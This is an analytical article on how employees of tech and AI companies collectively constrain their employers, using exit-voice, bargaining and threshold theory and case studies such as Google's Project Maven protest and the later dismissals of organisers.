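# Tech and AI company employees as a collective constraint on AI development

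## How employees can constrain an AI company

Employees of technology and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have at times acted together to change what their employers build, which customers they serve and how fast they work. They have written open letters, refused work, walked out, threatened to quit en masse and formed unions. This collective action drew wide attention in 2018, when Google staff protested against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. It has since spread to the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others.

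Interest in these employees comes partly from doubt about other checks on AI companies. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that governments often have more reason to rely on powerful companies than to restrain them, and therefore looks to the companies' researchers and engineers. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* calls their labour one of the key levers on the industry in the absence of legislation. It is less clear whether employees are a separate check from executives and the public.

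Staff can put pressure on management in several ways, and the simplest is to withhold work. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes a similar case from academia. In April 2018, 50 signatories pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean technical university, because they feared that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon stated that it would not do such work. The boycotters were potential collaborators, not KAIST's own staff, but they applied the same kind of pressure because KAIST needed people who could refuse to work with it.

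Employees can also leave, depriving the company of their skill and their knowledge of unfinished projects. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the observation that a person who resigns gives up all bargaining power with the former employer. Employees who credibly threaten to leave keep that power until they have to carry out the threat.

Disclosure is a third route. Insiders know about test results, contracts and internal disagreements that outsiders cannot see, and whistleblowers report wrongdoing or danger to an authority, the press or the public. Technology companies commonly use non-disclosure agreements, and Belfield notes that these limit what people can say even after they leave.

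The remaining way employees can constrain a company is by withdrawing the credibility they lend it. A company's assurance that its system is safe carries more weight when respected researchers support it, and good researchers attract others. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet", since they were in short supply and even soft influence could achieve a lot. His remark is stronger evidence than the same claim from an organiser, because he was an employer conceding that researchers had this influence.

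### Exit and voice

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who object to an organisation's course can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but not what it is. People who speak up can explain their reasons, but this takes effort and often requires others to join in. In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty keeps some people inside and arguing when they could leave.

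Hirschman argued that an organisation can lose its critics when leaving is easy. His example was a declining public school. The parents who care most about quality, and who could say what had gone wrong, are the first to move their children to private schools. The school loses pupils but faces little financial pressure to improve, and its officials may even welcome the drop in complaints. He saw the same pattern in Latin America, where rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. By this reasoning, when a safety researcher quits an AI company in protest, the remaining staff are, on average, slightly more content with management.

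Exit also does little when the alternatives are alike. Hirschman imagined three carmakers that all sell unsafe cars. Customers can keep switching among them without making any car safer. The frontier AI companies are not identical, but Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes them as one tightly connected ecosystem. They invest in one another, rely on the same cloud providers and hire from the same small pool of people. A researcher who leaves one company because it is moving too fast may well find that the next is moving just as fast.

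Brian Barry objected in 1974 that exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up) are separate decisions, so a person can do both, for example by resigning with a public letter. Hirschman later acknowledged that exit can also prompt voice, as it did in East Germany in 1989, when the flight of many citizens led others who wanted to stay to protest in the streets.

Scholars disagree more sharply about whether voice has any force without a threat to leave. In 2017, William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder built a formal model of Hirschman's scheme in which a citizen seeks a concession from a government. The government concedes only if keeping the citizen matters more to it than what it would give up, and only if the citizen would lose little enough by leaving to make the threat believable. When both conditions hold, the citizen does not even need to complain. Their example was the Wallenberg family,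 which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Swedish governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have moved its money abroad.

On the other hand, people who can't leave have the strongest motive to organise, and networks of colleagues who trust each other form only where people stay. Both mechanisms plausibly operate in an AI company. Somewhat like the Wallenbergs, a star researcher with offers from rivals may get a project changed just by showing disapproval, which leaves no evidence to study. An ordinary engineer has to find colleagues willing to act together.

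### Bargaining power

Bargaining power is the ability to inflict losses on the other side for not agreeing, and to withstand one's own. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis use this idea in *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions* (2010) to explain who prevails in a strike. A union wants the employer to lose sales without union members losing wages or jobs, and the employer wants the reverse. They list five factors that affect bargaining power, which Belfield applied to AI staff.

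Employees' power to constrain a company depends partly on its product. A strike hurts a firm with perishable goods sooner than a firm with a full warehouse. Belfield reasoned that technology services need continual maintenance, and that companies selling to the public have more to fear from bad publicity. Google depends on ordinary users, whereas Palantir, a data-analysis company, depends on a smaller number of large clients. The maintenance argument looks weaker for a company whose product is a trained model, because the model keeps answering users while the researchers who made it are on strike. The strike delays the next model, which may still hurt the company in a close race.

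When employees stop work, some employers can carry on with easily found replacements, or with a skeleton crew of managers and employees who keep working. AI companies would struggle to do so. Brookings' *Researchers united* contrasts them with ordinary technology firms, where thousands of people could fill most roles. It reports one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but standout researchers receive pay packages of $5 million or more a year. Belfield expected employees to lose some of this leverage if companies moved from research towards implementation, which needs less skill. AI systems that do research could reduce it further.

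The main general economic condition is whether other workers are available. In 2020, Belfield found estimates of the talent pool ranging from 22,400 to 300,000 people, a range so wide that the estimates almost certainly counted different kinds of workers. Pay was better evidence, and it suggested that demand exceeded supply. Specialists with little or no industry experience could already make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock.

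Bargaining favours employers. The larger side can outlast the smaller, and most AI staff have had no union at all. According to IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too*, only 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services belong to one. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis explain that the American federal statute protecting organising exempts supervisors, and that the labour board and courts have added exceptions for "managerial" and "confidential" employees. Many professionals therefore fall outside its protection, even some with minimal supervisory duties, and a senior researcher who leads a team could easily be one of them.

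The remaining factor is the employees' commitment to collective action, meaning whether they will hold together or cross the picket line. Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. This suggests that people in AI will leave over principle, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they will act together, since each of them may have left alone.

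Belfield concluded that the product, the production technology and the economic conditions all favoured staff, that the structure of bargaining did not, and that commitment had been fairly strong. A rough inequality shows how such factors might combine in one dispute. It is an illustration only. Management yields when:

*expected departures × replacement cost + cost of delay + reputational loss > value of the disputed project*

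Unvested equity, shares that employees lose if they leave before a set date, can reduce their leverage over a company. In an example with invented numbers, 200 employees sign a letter against a project worth $350 million to the company. Executives think each signatory has a one-in-five chance of leaving if they ignore the letter, so they expect 40 departures. Replacing those employees would cost $5 million each, or $200 million. Delays to other work would cost $150 million and damage to the company's reputation $50 million, for a total of $400 million, so management drops the project. If the signatories held enough unvested equity to halve their chance of leaving, the departures would cost $100 million and the total would fall to $300 million. Management would then go ahead with the project, even though the signatories' opinion of it was the same.

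The effect of a threat by employees depends on what executives expect them to do, so employees have a reason to make the threat look firm and executives have a reason to test it. Keeping a project may also be worth more to executives than its revenue, because an executive who gives way once may expect another letter soon and will accept some loss to avoid it.

### The risk of signing first

Employees have an incentive to let others sign a protest letter, because those who don't sign benefit just as much if the protest succeeds, without risking dismissal or a stalled career. The risk to each signatory falls as more people sign, because management can more easily punish five people than five hundred.

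In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. An engineer whose visa depends on the job would presumably have a higher threshold than a famous colleague.

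Granovetter's best-known illustration is a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1 and will join once one other person has, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the crowd is almost identical, but nobody is willing to be second and the riot ends with one rioter.

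In general, let *r(t)* be the proportion of people who have joined by time *t*, and let *F(x)* be the proportion whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then *r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]*, because the people who take part in the next round are exactly those whose thresholds the current turnout has met. The process stops when *F(r) = r*, because the current turnout then meets the thresholds of only the people who have already joined.

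Granovetter warned that it is hazardous to infer individual opinions from a collective outcome. At a company where nobody protests, many employees may be willing to sign a letter once two colleagues have. A letter with a thousand names may include many people who would never have signed first. Organisers can collect names in private and publish them only once the list is long, so that nobody has to be among the first to sign in public.

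### Experts and vetoes

Besides the bargaining power staff have over their employer, Belfield considered why governments and executives listen to AI researchers at all. He drew on the concept of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts in a field who share beliefs about how it works and a common policy aim. Nuclear weapons scientists and strategists formed such a community in the run-up to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The clearest case in AI was the campaign against autonomous weapons, for which some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 open letter.

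Belfield used a list by the political scientist Mai'a Cross of five conditions under which expert communities tend to persuade: (1) the issue is uncertain and prominent; (2) the experts have access to decision-makers; (3) the field has respected data, and the experts' aims fit existing institutional norms; (4) they intervene early, while the question is still technical; and (5) their coalition is credible and more united than its rivals. He thought that AI researchers met all five reasonably well, but expected their influence to shrink as the subject became less novel and the terms of debate became fixed. Even then their record was mixed, as they had put autonomous weapons on the international agenda but had not won a ban.

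Belfield's other framework, which appears only in an appendix, treats employees as a veto player, an actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He saw military AI in the United States as a game among government, management and staff, and suggested that government and management had believed they were the only players. In the veto player theory of the political scientist George Tsebelis, change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each collective player is more united.

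Saying that employees hold a veto somewhat overstates their power. Management needs their consent only while it cannot replace them, whereas a parliament's consent is legally required. A veto also protects only what already exists. In 2020 the leading American AI organisations did little work on autonomous weapons, so employees who wanted to keep things that way had only to refuse. Once a company has signed the contracts and assigned the teams, the same employees need management to agree to a change.

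Belfield's whole analysis depends on two questions he left open. The first is the future supply of talent. He expected more graduates, but a doctorate in machine learning takes four years in Britain and six in the United States, and demand might grow just as fast. Demand for elite researchers has kept up so far. Axios found in August 2026 that companies still struggled to keep them, even with enormous pay and computing resources. This is weak evidence about the bargaining position of the thousands of lesser-known engineers who make up most of the signatories of most open letters.

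A larger workforce may also be less cohesive. The researchers of 2020 had gone to the same few conferences for years and shared strong professional norms. Belfield wondered whether a much larger workforce would absorb those norms, though he also thought university courses on AI ethics might make newcomers more willing to object. IPS Journal reports that technology workers often see themselves as professionals on management's side, which discourages organising, but that many chose the career because they believed technology could benefit society. That belief can turn them against an employer who seems to betray it.

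### Four tests

A protest can attract thousands of signatures and change nothing, or it can coincide with a change that management had already planned. Four tests help distinguish these cases.

Employees are an independent check when they want something executives do not and act without being driven by public pressure. When employees and executives want the same thing, a staff letter strengthens the executives' position but is not evidence of a separate check. When a company retreats because its customers are angry, the customers deserve most of the credit. Employee pressure and public pressure are often hard to separate, since Belfield counts skill at winning media attention among the staff's own strengths. Knowing whether employees objected before the public outcry or joined it afterward helps distinguish the two.

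Employee pressure has an effect when it changes a decision, for example by leading the company to drop a contract or postpone a release. A meeting with the chief executive or a new statement of principles counts for little until a decision follows from it.

*Substitution.* A refusal has less effect if another team, company or machine does the work anyway. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis describe how substitution weakened unions across the rich world. Once firms could subcontract work abroad, strikers could lose their jobs even if they were more productive than their replacements. A refusal that only moves a project to a rival may still delay it or raise its price, but much the same technology gets built.

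A change won by employees is durable if it lasts after attention moves on and the organisers leave. A written rule may remain in force, though management can usually rewrite it. In 2020 Belfield judged that activism in the AI community had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between American technology firms and the military. Five years later Reis pointed to signs that big AI companies were taking on more military work, with less resistance from their workers.

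## Google staff and Project Maven, 2018

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military operations, beginning with image recognition. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon wanted software to pick out and classify objects in the footage. The Intercept (2018) reported that the department had asked bidders to help analysts interpret images from 1,100 drones so that the military could better target its bombing of the Islamic State.

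Google won part of the Project Maven work in September 2017 and did not announce it. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), the company took the job through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, on terms that barred press releases without both sides' consent. Some of the people involved were already worried, though more about publicity than about drones. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, called the deal "red meat to the media" and urged colleagues to protect the company's image. Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, predicted that the news would get out and suggested, without success, that Google release it first.

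### From the disclosure to the June decision

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. Employees questioned it at a companywide meeting, where Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended it. The company later described the work as "non-offensive", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*.

Staff then circulated a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* includes the signatories' demands that Google cancel Project Maven, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The signatories also warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and "its ability to compete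 for talent", and they could contribute to both harms themselves.

By 4 April more than 3,100 people had signed, including dozens of senior engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) puts the April total at about 4,000, or roughly 5% of the workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company spokesman said that most of the early signatories had joined before Google could explain the project, which may be true, but several hundred more people signed afterwards.

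About a dozen employees resigned. Wccftech's *Google Goes Through First Known Mass Resignations as Employees Quit* quotes one who had become steadily less impressed with how the company listened to people's concerns. Another could no longer recommend Google to anyone in good faith and saw little reason to stay. These people had raised objections before they resigned, and the second was also describing how Google had lost an employee's help with recruiting. Outside the company, more than 700 academics signed a letter asking Google to end the contract and to promise not to develop military technology.

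Fortune (2018) reported that on 1 June Greene told cloud staff the 18-month contract would end in March 2019 and there would be "no follow-on to Maven". The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google let it run its full term and made no promise that day to refuse other military AI work.

Pichai published Google's AI principles on 7 June. He listed seven general objectives and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

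Staff had asked Google to stay out of warfare technology altogether, but the principles let the company judge what a system's principal purpose was. Software that labels objects in drone footage might well have been allowed under them, since Google had already called Maven non-offensive.

In October Google also withdrew from bidding for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its new principles and that it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract. The missing certifications would have been a problem without any protest, so the employees' protest can explain only part of the decision.

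### What the contract was worth

Greene told staff that Maven was worth "only" $9 million. In the leaked emails from Google's sales team, written in September 2017, Black put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She expected the budget to grow to $250 million a year. She also considered Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing and called the fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless".

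These figures give very different results in the previous section's inequality, under which management yields when departures, delay and lost reputation would cost more than the project is worth. If replacing each employee cost $400,000, about a year's pay for an AI specialist at the time, the dozen resignations would have cost Google $4.8 million, roughly a third of the $15 million contract. Another 26 departures, fewer than 1% of the signatories, would have raised the cost above the contract's full value.

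If the project was worth $250 million a year, executives would have had to expect 625 departures, or about 16% of the signatories, before the cost of replacing them matched one year's revenue. The threat is even weaker if each worker costs less to replace. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019), a survey of British technology workers, cites an estimate of £30,000 for each worker a company loses. At that rate, losing all 4,000 signatories would have cost £120 million, or about $160 million.

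Fear of resignations alone is therefore unlikely to explain the decision, unless executives thought that the people leaving would be exceptionally hard to replace. Damage to Google's reputation could have cost far more than the resignations. Alphabet had revenue of about $137 billion in 2018, mostly from advertising, so losing 0.2% would have cost more than $250 million. The $250 million was also only a forecast, and it measured revenue rather than profit, so the project was probably worth less to Google than the figure suggests. Dropping Maven also did not mean giving up JEDI, for which Google remained a candidate for another four months.

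Staff and executives clearly wanted different things. Google had competed for Maven for five months, and Greene defended it when employees objected. The public's influence is harder to separate from that of the staff. Journalists disclosed the contract in the same month that the protest began, and The Intercept published the leaked emails the day before Greene's announcement. However, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) note in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* that media coverage focused on the backlash among staff. Maven therefore passes the test of independence reasonably well, and it passes the test of effect because Google gave up work that it had expected to expand.

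### Dragonfly and the walkout

In August 2018 the press revealed that Google was secretly developing Project Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would censor results to satisfy the Chinese government. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest, complaining that they did not know enough about the company's projects to make ethical decisions about their own work. Belfield quotes two employees who circulated the letter. They called organising against one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and thought that staff should not be the only safeguard.

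Google terminated Dragonfly, as Karan Bhatia, one of its vice-presidents, confirmed to a Senate committee in July 2019. But human rights groups had also campaigned against the search engine, members of Congress from both parties had questioned it, and Vice President Mike Pence had publicly called on Google to end it. This makes Dragonfly weaker evidence than Maven that staff can constrain a company without outside help. Whether another company would step in hardly mattered, because China already had censored search engines and the protesters mainly wanted Google not to build another.

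On 1 November some 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment, about five times as many as had signed the Maven letter. The New York Times had reported a week earlier that Google had paid a departing executive $90 million despite a harassment claim that the company found credible. Google soon stopped requiring employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration instead of court, and in 2019 it extended the change to other disputes. It did not meet the organisers' demand for an employee representative on the board, and the arbitration change covered only Google's own employees, leaving out many of the contractors who had joined the walkout.

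The walkout was about how Google treated its workers, so its result is weak evidence about their influence over what the company builds. It is better evidence of their ability to organise. A grievance about working conditions affects many people who would never have worked on a drone contract, and a company cannot satisfy them by giving the work to someone else.

### Letters at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce

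Employees at other companies had less success. In June 2018 staff at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote open letters against their companies' dealings with the US immigration and border agencies. Belfield suggests the Trump administration's separation of migrant families may have prompted the letters. Amazon's employees also wanted the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police. None of the three companies ended the contracts in response.

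Microsoft employees later asked their company to withdraw from JEDI. According to Aiken and colleagues, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had given two reasons for bidding: the people who defend the country needed support, and doing the work would give Microsoft a say in how the military used new technology. Microsoft kept its bid and won the contract in October 2019.

The size of JEDI might explain why Microsoft held firm over it, but not why companies kept much smaller immigration contracts. Belfield's point about products explains some of the difference. Microsoft and Salesforce sell largely to organisations, which are less likely than Google's users to leave over a controversy. That explanation works less well for Amazon, which has hundreds of millions of retail customers. The executives' own commitments probably mattered too. Smith had publicly defended military work as a matter of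 principle, so giving in would have meant abandoning that position as well as the contract. Google had tried to keep its part in Maven quiet, so it had less of a public position to abandon.

### Maven after Google

Google's departure did not stop Project Maven. A month after the contract became public, the Pentagon gave the programme another $100 million. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, states that Palantir stepped in shortly after Google withdrew and has been the main industry partner ever since. W. W. Norton's page for *Project Maven*, a 2026 history by the journalist Katrina Manson, also names Amazon and Microsoft among the companies whose algorithms the military used. According to the leaked Google emails, Amazon was already handling some of Maven's computing in 2017.

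The programme has since grown far beyond labelling drone footage. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors on a single map. An operator can select a target the software has detected, compare the weapons available nearby and order a strike. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in a US Army corps used the system to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff.

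In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract for the Maven system worth up to $480 million. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the system a program of record, which gives it its own line in the defence budget. Every US combatant command was using it by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

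The war with Iran increased demand further. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Another official said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

The protest failed the test of substitution. The staff may have delayed the Pentagon and deprived it of some excellent engineers, but there is no sign of lasting harm to the programme. They did keep Google out of the work, which was a real success for those who objected mainly to taking part in it themselves. For anyone who hoped to prevent AI-assisted targeting, the main result was a different supplier with more willing managers and staff.

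Google's restraint was only moderately durable. In 2022 the company won a share of the contract that replaced JEDI, and in February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge from its principles, less than seven years after adopting it. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts the events of 2018 with a new Pentagon AI deal that Google signed despite strong staff opposition.

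### Whom the protesters spoke for

The 4,000 people who signed the letter were about 5% of Google's workforce, and it doesn't show what the rest thought. The most direct evidence of wider opinion comes from a survey by Aiken and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas, and 160 replied. Asked how they generally felt about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, 38% were positive, 39% neutral and 24% negative. In a summary that contrasted the result with the Maven protest, CSET noted that only 7% were extremely negative.

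Respondents' willingness to do the work varied with its purpose. In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about one of five hypothetical Pentagon contracts that their employer might bid for. The share willing to work on the contract was 86% when it was to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States and 42% when it was to make American soldiers more effective in battle with augmented-reality headsets. The groups were tiny, and only 19 people read the headset description, so the 42% were eight people. The gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was still statistically significant, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

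Respondents who read about a battlefield contract most often said they would avoid working on it. Very few in any group said they would resign or join a public protest. Quiet avoidance limits employees' bargaining power, because a manager can give the project to the many colleagues who do not mind. The responses also fit Granovetter's model, in which many people who object do not act until others have.

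The low response rate is the survey's main weakness. Aiken and colleagues found that respondents resembled the wider group in location, activities and employer size, but could not tell whether their attitudes differed. CSET later put the figures at 164 responses and a 1.4% response rate, which would make the problem worse. The survey also took place two years after the Maven protest and covered many companies, so it can't show what Google employees thought in 2018.

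A larger survey by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, found a similar pattern. RAND received answers from 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, though only 1.1% of those it approached responded. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force without supervision. According to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, at least a third of respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses. Nearly 90% of all participants nevertheless thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression.

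Miller and Coldicutt surveyed technology workers in Britain for the think tank Doteveryone to find out whether they act on their objections. The polling company Ipsos MORI questioned 1,010 workers online in February and March 2019. It found that 28% had seen decisions about a technology that they thought could harm people or society, and 18% of that group had left their company as a result. Among people working in AI, 59% had seen such decisions, and 27% of those had left. Belfield's figure for departures among AI workers comes from this survey.

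These results come from a small number of people. Across the whole sample, 287 people had seen a harmful decision and 53 had left over one, and only some of them worked in AI. Their concerns ranged from addictive products to job losses and poor testing, so the survey provides no specific evidence about military work. Most surprisingly, 79% of those who reported a concern, inside or outside the company, said that someone had resolved it satisfactorily, as did 93% of the AI workers who reported one. If that is even roughly accurate, most successful objections never become public, and a history of open letters consists largely of cases in which private persuasion failed.

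On this evidence, the Maven protesters did not speak for most AI professionals if they were claiming that technology companies should have nothing to do with the military. Their objection to lethal uses was more representative. Maven fell somewhere between non-lethal and lethal uses, because Google's software would only label images, but the military wanted the labels partly to choose targets.

### The democratic objection

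Critics of the protest argued that employees had no business obstructing the defence policy of an elected government, because voters cannot remove Google engineers as they can a president or a member of Congress. Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive of Amazon, said that the country would be "in trouble" if big technology companies turned their backs on the Department of Defense. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, argued that a country that sends soldiers into danger owes them the tools they need.

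Differences between engineers and the public strengthen this argument. In a 2018 survey that Aiken and colleagues compare with their own, Americans trusted university researchers most to develop AI in the public interest, and trusted the military almost as much. AI professionals trusted the military considerably less. ExecutiveGov reports that fewer than 2% of RAND's Silicon Valley respondents had served in the armed forces, compared with almost 20% of the engineers at defence contractors. If AI staff could block military projects, a rather unusual group would be imposing its views on everyone else.

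The simplest reply is that the employees did not block the project. Congress had not ordered Google to work on Maven, and the Pentagon was free to hire another company, which it did. A person who declines to build a weapon is exercising the ordinary freedom to choose their work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, opposed all military use of the technology and worried that military organisations "put duty before morality". Someone who shares that view can hardly accept that an election result obliges them to take part.

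However, this reply is convincing only because the government could easily turn to other companies. Had the staff of every capable company refused, the government could not have carried out its policy, and their individual choices would have amounted to something close to a veto. The democratic objection therefore grows stronger as employees become more effective at checking military AI.

The signatories of the Google letter also wanted more than a right to refuse the work themselves, which would have let individuals transfer to other teams. They wanted the whole company to give up warfare technology, including colleagues who would have been glad to do the work. The CSET survey suggests there were many such colleagues. That demand needs an argument about how a company should make decisions, because freedom of conscience does not justify it.

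Defenders of the protest can reply that nobody elected Google's executives either, and that the executives took the contract without telling the public or most of their staff. Reis points out in *Design Concept* (2026) that technology companies answer mainly to private interests even as they gain influence over international affairs. If executives who expect $250 million a year from the work would otherwise decide in private, removing employees' influence would not obviously make the process more democratic. The protest also drew wider attention to the contract, giving voters and their representatives a better chance to debate it.

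That argument supports disclosure and public debate more strongly than refusal. Many technology workers would apparently prefer such matters to be settled by law. In Miller and Coldicutt's survey, more of them chose government regulation than any other means of making companies consider the social consequences of technology. The AI workers among them had more faith in company policies, such as the one Google's staff had just won.

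## Dismissals, unions and protests at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, 2019–2025

In the spring of 2019, Google employees could still get a decision reversed within days. The company had announced an outside council on AI ethics whose members included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Employees objected to her record on immigrants and on gay and transgender people, and their letter calling for her removal gathered 2,556 signatures, according to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2024). Google dissolved the whole council nine days after announcing it. The company gave up little by doing so, because the council had not yet met and had no power over products. Employees who opposed contracts met a much harsher response.

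### Google and Amazon dismiss organisers

Google first made it harder for employees to organise. Executives ended weekly all-staff meetings, restricted which internal documents employees could open and discouraged political discussion at work, as Bergen and Eidelson describe in *Google Employees Fired Amid Activism Plan Federal Labor Complaint* (2019). Employees had questioned executives about Maven at a companywide meeting, and in 2019 some found signs in internal documents that Google wanted to work for US Customs and Border Protection. The company also hired IRI Consultants, which advises employers on keeping unions out.

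On 25 November 2019 Google fired four software engineers: Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. Duke, Rivers and Waldman had organised colleagues against work for US Customs and Border Protection. Berland had signed up for alerts about changes to some colleagues' calendars, hoping to learn what IRI Consultants, a firm Google had hired, was doing. Google said the four had repeatedly broken its data security rules by opening and sharing material unrelated to their jobs. Weeks later it fired Kathryn Spiers, who had written a pop-up message that told colleagues visiting IRI's website that they had the right to organise.

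The engineers complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces US law on organising. In December 2020 the NLRB accused Google of illegally spying on several workers and of firing Berland and Spiers to stop their activism (Fortune, *Google illegally fired two activist employees, NLRB says*, 2020). The board had rejected the other three engineers' claims under President Trump, but it revived them after President Biden replaced its general counsel. Berland settled first, on undisclosed terms (Eidelson, *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism*, 2021).

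The remaining four settled in March 2022, after a judge ordered Google to hand over documents about its dealings with IRI. None got their jobs back, and the documents stayed secret, according to Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*. By then the judge's rulings had exposed Project Vivian, an internal campaign that Google's director of employment law described as a way to convince employees "that unions suck". The settlement left open whether American labour law protects protests against an employer's clients. Google's lawyer had denied that it does.

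The NLRB can order a company to reinstate a worker with back pay, but it cannot impose punitive damages. An employer that loses mostly pays wages it would have owed anyway, years late, and the organiser is out of the workplace in the meantime. Spiers had spent two years seeking reinstatement while the colleagues she wanted to organise with left Google one by one. Five people were a tiny fraction of a workforce of more than 100,000, but in Granovetter's imaginary riot, losing one person willing to go second was enough to keep the other 98 from joining.

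More than 8,700 Amazon employees signed a letter in 2019 asking for a plan to cut the company's carbon emissions. That September, one day before a planned staff walkout, Jeff Bezos promised that Amazon would reach net zero by 2040. The timing suggests that employees had some effect, though a worldwide climate protest planned for the same day as the walkout may also have influenced the pledge. Amazon did not meet the employees' demand that it stop selling AI and cloud services to oil companies.

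In January 2020, after Amazon warned some of these critics that they were breaking its rules on talking to the press, more than 350 employees criticised the company under their own names on a single day. Amazon took no known action against the group. Three months later it fired two of the leaders, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, who had also publicly criticised its treatment of warehouse workers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Amazon said they had repeatedly violated internal policies. In 2021 it settled with both and agreed to pay their lost wages.

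Some earlier employee demands succeeded in these years, with outside help. In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software, two years after its staff asked it to. That month, Microsoft employees asked their company to cancel a contract with the Seattle police. Microsoft ignored the request but soon barred the police from using its facial recognition, as Nedzhvetskaya and Tan recount. Both companies acted during mass protests against the police killing of George Floyd, and just after IBM had left the facial recognition business. The public deserves most of the credit, since Amazon had resisted its own employees for two years.

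### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, where their job was to find ethical problems in AI systems. In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of ever larger language models, including their environmental impact and tendency to reproduce bias. Google was already using a large language model in its search engine.

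Managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for doing so and said she would otherwise arrange to leave. In early December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says Google fired her, but the company has always called it a resignation. According to Fortune (2020), Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on reducing the problems it raised.

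An open letter supporting Timnit Gebru had 2,060 signatures from Google employees and 2,658 from outsiders within days, according to Computing's *Google employees express anger over 'sacking' of Timnit Gebru*. More than 2,600 employees eventually signed. Gebru's team wanted Google to offer her a more senior position, apologise and publicly commit to academic integrity. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2020), they argued that research like theirs must be able to contest the company's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas".

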